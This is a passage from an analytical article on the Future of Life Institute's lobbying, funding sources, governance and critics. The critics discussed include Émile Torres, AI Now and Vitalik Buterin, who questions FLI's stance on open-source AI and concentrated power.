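Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from clients with AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. At $90,000 a quarter, FLI's payments to Dentons would be about 0.3% of that. The $92 million overstates AI lobbying because it includes fees for other issues in the same filings. But it also leaves out what Meta, Microsoft, Google and other companies, FLI's main opponents in many of these debates, spent on their own lobbyists. One in-house report for the third quarter of 2024 lists $230,000 in spending (U.S. Senate, 2024), which is more than half a year of FLI's payments to Dentons.

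Counts of lobbyists show a similar imbalance. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that Microsoft had 63 lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, Meta 55, Amazon 48 and Google 45. Congress.wiki lists four for FLI between January 2025 and March 2026. Corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of the lobbyist-client pairs that the study counted. But the study searched for any mention of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles, so a lobbyist who worked only briefly on AI counts the same as one who worked on nothing else.

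The gap was probably narrower when FLI started. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 1,332 people lobbying on AI in 2022 and 3,101 in 2024, and the number of clients rose from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that the number of organisations lobbying on AI grew by more than 20% in the first half of 2024, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the startups lobbying more. FLI was therefore lobbying Congress before most of the industry took an interest, as it did in Brussels, but its results in Washington are harder to identify. According to Tanglis and O'Grady, Congress had passed no significant regulation of AI by early 2026, so there is no American counterpart to the AI Act in which to look for FLI's influence. Congress did pass the CHIPS and Science Act, but chip makers and research universities also wanted it, and it would very likely have passed without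 FLI.

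## Criticism of FLI's money and influence, and its replies

FLI's critics disagree with one another nearly as much as with FLI. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions for the US broadcaster NPR, describes many "competing voices and ideologies" instead of two opposing sides. Some researchers think FLI worries about the wrong dangers. Vitalik Buterin shares FLI's fears but distrusts the remedies it proposes, and groups funded by AI investors want much less regulation. FLI can hardly be both a front for the AI industry and a threat to it, so some of these critics must be wrong.

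### One fortune and five directors

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative American group, claims that a small network of donors has given more than $611 million to political candidates, campaign groups and AI safety organisations, including FLI. It puts Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, at the centre of this network. Nathan Leamer, who runs the campaign group Build American AI, told the New York Post that this "huge ecosystem" pushes "AI doomerism with zero regard for the consequences".

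*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a Pixel Envy blog post about the Post's article, shows that both critics have interests of their own. Build American AI belongs to Leading the Future, a political fund whose contributors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which received $1 million from President Trump.

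FLI's accounts also don't support the charge well. From 2023 to 2025, donors other than the Lightcone Foundation gave FLI $748,155. One individual gave $600,000 of that, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile from the conservative Capital Research Center. Unless Lightcone has other large donors, FLI's money comes mainly from Buterin, not Moskovitz. In 2022, FLI even made a small grant to Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation.

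A simpler complaint still stands, which is that a single windfall lets a handful of people campaign on a scale that few other nonprofits can match. Buterin himself makes a version of it in the post on X quoted by CryptoPotato, where he worries about "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools".

FLI mostly addresses the donor in its reply. It calls Buterin's gift unconditional and says he "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making". It also refuses money from governments, Big Tech and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

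Buterin's own dissent is the best evidence that he does not control FLI, since a donor who did would not have needed to complain about it on X. Malwa (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, for the news site CoinDesk, that Buterin raised his concerns with FLI on "several occasions" before going public.

But the same fact strengthens the complaint about a small group. Because Buterin gave everything at once, neither he nor anyone else can withhold money if the directors choose badly, as a yearly donor could. This makes FLI independent, as it says, but it also means that its five directors answer to very few people.

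Whether FLI's money and influence are "outsized" depends on the comparison. Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, nearly three times what FLI spent that year. More than half of FLI's spending was grants. FLI is very large compared with other nonprofits. Its 2025 spending was roughly 20 times The Future Society's 2023 budget.

Outsiders were also slow to learn the size of Buterin's gift. In January 2023, VICE World News described it as $25 million for grants, less than 4% of the value FLI had recorded.

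### The exception for Jaan Tallinn

"With the exception of Jaan Tallinn", the Future of Life Institute wrote in the version of its finances page that covered 2024, "donors do not influence FLI's positions." Tallinn has given FLI money and has sat on its board since the beginning.

The current page says that Tallinn "has donated to FLI in the past" and has one of five votes on a board whose members all follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. It also says that no other donor influences FLI's positions. The page therefore still makes an exception for Tallinn, but it now presents him as an ordinary director who once gave money rather than as a donor with influence. Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* keeps the older wording, so FLI may simply have edited one page and forgotten the other.

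FLI also reworded its description of the board. According to the older page, the directors and staff teams decided policy positions together. The newer page says that the teams develop the positions and the board "makes sure" that they fit FLI's mission. If that reflects a real change, Tallinn has less say than before. According to the FAQ, however, the policy team and the board still decide together. Neither version of the finances page gives the size or dates of Tallinn's donations, which readers would need to judge how much the exception matters.

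### The Nya Dagbladet offer

In August 2022, FLI wrote to the editor of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish far-right news site, that it intended to give $100,000 to a foundation the site was setting up. Tegmark signed the letter. Expo, a Swedish anti-racist magazine, found the letter in public records because the site had sent it to a county authority as proof of funding. Expo calls the site pro-Nazi. Nya Dagbladet has published Holocaust revisionism, and before the 2022 election one of its editors urged readers to vote for the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement.

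The Future of Life Institute (FLI) never paid the grant. Its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes a seven-step process in which the fourth step is a letter of intent, followed by further checks, a binding contract and payment. FLI says that during the further checks it found that the site supported "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart, and that it rejected the proposal in November.

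A rejection in November would have come before Expo's first questions in mid-December, but only FLI's account supports the November date. Markus Andersson, the site's editor, would have received the rejection, but he declined to comment to VICE.

FLI handled the questions poorly. Tegmark first told Expo that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia", which was defensible only if a signed letter of intent doesn't count as approval. He stopped replying once Expo showed him the letter. FLI later explained that his mother had died on the day Expo first wrote. Anthony Aguirre, a fellow director, then told Expo that FLI had paid nothing and referred further questions back to Tegmark. Two days before Christmas, Expo received a letter from Dentons, the firm that also lobbied for FLI in Washington.

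When the article appeared in January 2023, Tegmark complained on an online forum about a "clickbait title" and pointed out that the Swedish state had given the site $30,000. But in a fuller statement a few days later, FLI expressed deep regret and promised to ask unfamiliar applicants for more information earlier in the process.

Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the site. FLI denied nepotism, saying that the site never paid Shapiro and that the proposal asked for no money for him. This reply addresses whether he stood to profit, but not whether he brought the two sides together. When Expo asked him about this, he replied, "I have no comment on that."

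The case shows that FLI's president, who also sat on its three-person grants team, could promise money to an extremist outlet before anyone at FLI had looked closely at what it published. It doesn't show that FLI sympathised with the outlet, and $100,000 was a tiny part of FLI's grants that year.

### Present harms

Émile Torres, a philosopher, objects to FLI's whole outlook. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. In InfluenceWatch's summary of the argument, followers of these movements dream of using AI to re-engineer humanity, make people immortal and settle the stars. Many want to pour billions into AI without regulation, while others, including FLI, want the same future but fear that something will go wrong on the way. On this view,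 FLI's dispute with the AI companies is between people who share the same goals, and it excludes people whom AI harms today.

InfluenceWatch's summary also includes a more practical complaint from other scientists, that FLI puts future threats ahead of immediate ones such as job losses. The worry is that lawmakers have little time for AI, and that a committee hearing about extinction won't deal with biased software or surveillance.

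FLI denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism. This denial is narrow because longtermism is an idea rather than an organisation. InfluenceWatch lists Founders Pledge, an effective altruist group, among FLI's past funders. But FLI's mission doesn't commit it to the philosophy Torres attacks, because a person can want to prevent human extinction for the sake of people alive today.

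In its current FAQ, FLI lists addiction, psychological damage to children, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as present harms, and says these dangers "are destroying lives today". This wording may partly be a response to the criticism, but FLI did some work on present harms before 2025. It asked for a broader EU ban on manipulative AI, campaigned on autonomous weapons, and invited research proposals on how AI affects poverty and health.

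The AI Act is the best test of whether FLI crowded out other concerns, because both camps lobbied on it. During its negotiation, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published a brief on general-purpose AI. The brief's lead contributors included Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West, Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher and one of the best-known critics of talk about AI catastrophe. More than 50 people and organisations joined them.

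They argued that these models had already caused wide-ranging harm, that companies building products on top of them could not fix the problems, and that the original developers should not escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer. They therefore wanted the law to cover development as well as use. FLI took almost exactly the same position on this question, which was the most disputed in the Act.

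They differed over the details. The brief warned that narrow evaluation methods could turn into a "superficial checkbox exercise", and it called for a definition that went well beyond chatbots. The computing threshold in the final Act is based on a model's likely capability rather than the harm it has caused, so it suits FLI's concerns better than Gebru's. But the Act also kept its duties for high-risk uses, and it is hard to find a protection against present harms that FLI's lobbying removed.

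Public attention is harder to measure than law. FLI says in its *FLI 2023 Annual Report* (2025) that its pause letter gained over 33,000 signatures and "catalyzed a global conversation about AI risk". If so, FLI did change what people talked about, which is what these critics object to. But the new conversation may have added to the older one about present harms without replacing it. In the United States, at least, laws on catastrophe did not displace laws on present harms, because Congress had passed no major law on either by early 2026.

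### Musk and Silicon Valley

Some of the same scientists go further and accuse FLI of serving technology companies whose interests differ from the public's. Elon Musk is the obvious link. He gave FLI $10 million in 2015, and VICE reports that he gave another $4 million in 2021, which would account for most of the cash FLI received that year. VICE also describes him as an external adviser to FLI. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later, which gave the accusation some support.

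Tegmark told VICE that Musk was "only one of many prominent members" of the science and technology world to have supported FLI, and that he had no role in its grants. The funding record partly supports Tegmark, since Musk's two gifts come to about 2% of the recorded value of Buterin's. FLI now says it refuses donations from certain companies, including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. It doesn't say whether it would accept a personal gift from someone who owns a large part of such a company.

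Tallinn is a closer link, because directors help decide what FLI does. He was an early investor in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and Fortune (2020) reports that this experience first made him fear superhuman AI. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. FLI's ban on company donations doesn't cover its directors' investments, so FLI can truthfully say it takes no money from Anthropic even if a director owns Anthropic shares.

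FLI's positions in Brussels mostly didn't suit the industry, which suggests that these links hadn't made it an industry voice. FLI wanted binding duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and Politico Europe reported in 2022 that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. A year later, Tegmark publicly attacked Mistral's lobbyist.

A subtler argument is that big companies can gain from rules they complain about, since they can afford lawyers and testing that a small rival can't. This happens in other industries, but the advantage is greatest when the rules apply to everyone. FLI wanted to shift duties from small companies that build on a model to the large ones that make it, and Google and Microsoft evidently didn't expect to benefit from that.

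FLI has since moved further from the companies. In October 2025 it organised a statement, reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), that called for a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than people until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. A company hoping to build such a system would lose a great deal if governments agreed, and so would its shareholders, including any on FLI's board.

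The industry is divided, however. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that opposes Leading the Future and backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Pixel Envy sees the American fight as a contest over whether OpenAI or Anthropic writes the rules. FLI may sometimes side with Anthropic on a particular bill, but it fits neither camp well because it wants to stop both companies from building the systems they are racing to build.

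### Open-source AI and concentrated power

Buterin's March 2026 criticism is the most awkward for FLI because he accepts that AI could be catastrophic. It mainly targets FLI's recent strategy, but it is also relevant to the lobbying and public campaigns of 2022 to 2024.

His main example is biosafety. He says FLI's approach is to build guards into AI models and DNA-making equipment so that they refuse to produce anything dangerous. He thinks this is fragile because people can trick a model into ignoring its guards or retrain it to remove them. Retraining is easiest with open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, so someone who relies entirely on guards will be tempted to ban open-source AI. Once only a few companies are allowed to hold powerful models, the next temptation is to "support one good-guy AI company to establish global dominance", as Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s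 SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes him.

Buterin also argues that governments restricting a dangerous technology usually exempt their own national security agencies, which he considers a common source of the danger. He gives leaks from government laboratories as an example.

FLI did not immediately answer CoinDesk's questions. According to Buterin, FLI's justification is that AGI is approaching quickly and that somebody has to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. The concern about lobbying is well founded, since the companies spend much more than FLI. The claim about AGI has held up too, since AI has advanced very fast since 2021. Neither is a reply to the objection that the rules FLI wants might concentrate power.

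Buterin also says that FLI's turn to "cultural and political action" departed from the plan it had shown him. This is only partly convincing, because FLI was already lobbying in Brussels in the year of the gift, and perhaps in Washington even earlier. But the scale of its work grew, above all in marketing, and Buterin could not have foreseen that when he expected FLI to raise $10 million to $25 million from his tokens.

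The chain from guards to a single dominant company is weaker than it looks, because each step is only a temptation. The prohibition on superintelligence that FLI calls for would also rule out the last step, since it would bind a well-meaning company as much as any other. Buterin says he is "heartened" by *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, and notes that FLI has also studied ways to avoid concentrating power. FLI endorsed the declaration alongside groups as different as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

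His point about national security is harder to answer. The governments most likely to enforce a prohibition are also the ones with the strongest military reasons to exempt themselves. A ban that stopped companies but not armies would concentrate power in the way he fears.

Buterin prefers to fund defences, and his recent funding includes about $40 million for secure hardware and related systems. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) had already argued that some technologies can reduce the harm that others do, and that people should deliberately develop those. He thanked Tallinn for feedback on the essay, so at least one of FLI's directors knew his views more than two years before he went public.

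Such defences would help against hackers and perhaps engineered diseases, but they wouldn't stop a laboratory from training a system it can't control. Buterin seems to accept that they are not enough by themselves. In his latest essay, which isn't about FLI, he argues against letting one supposedly safe company seek a decisive lead. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* lists international oversight and open access to models among the safeguards he proposes. He and FLI now both want governments to restrain the leading AI companies, and they probably still disagree most about open-source AI.
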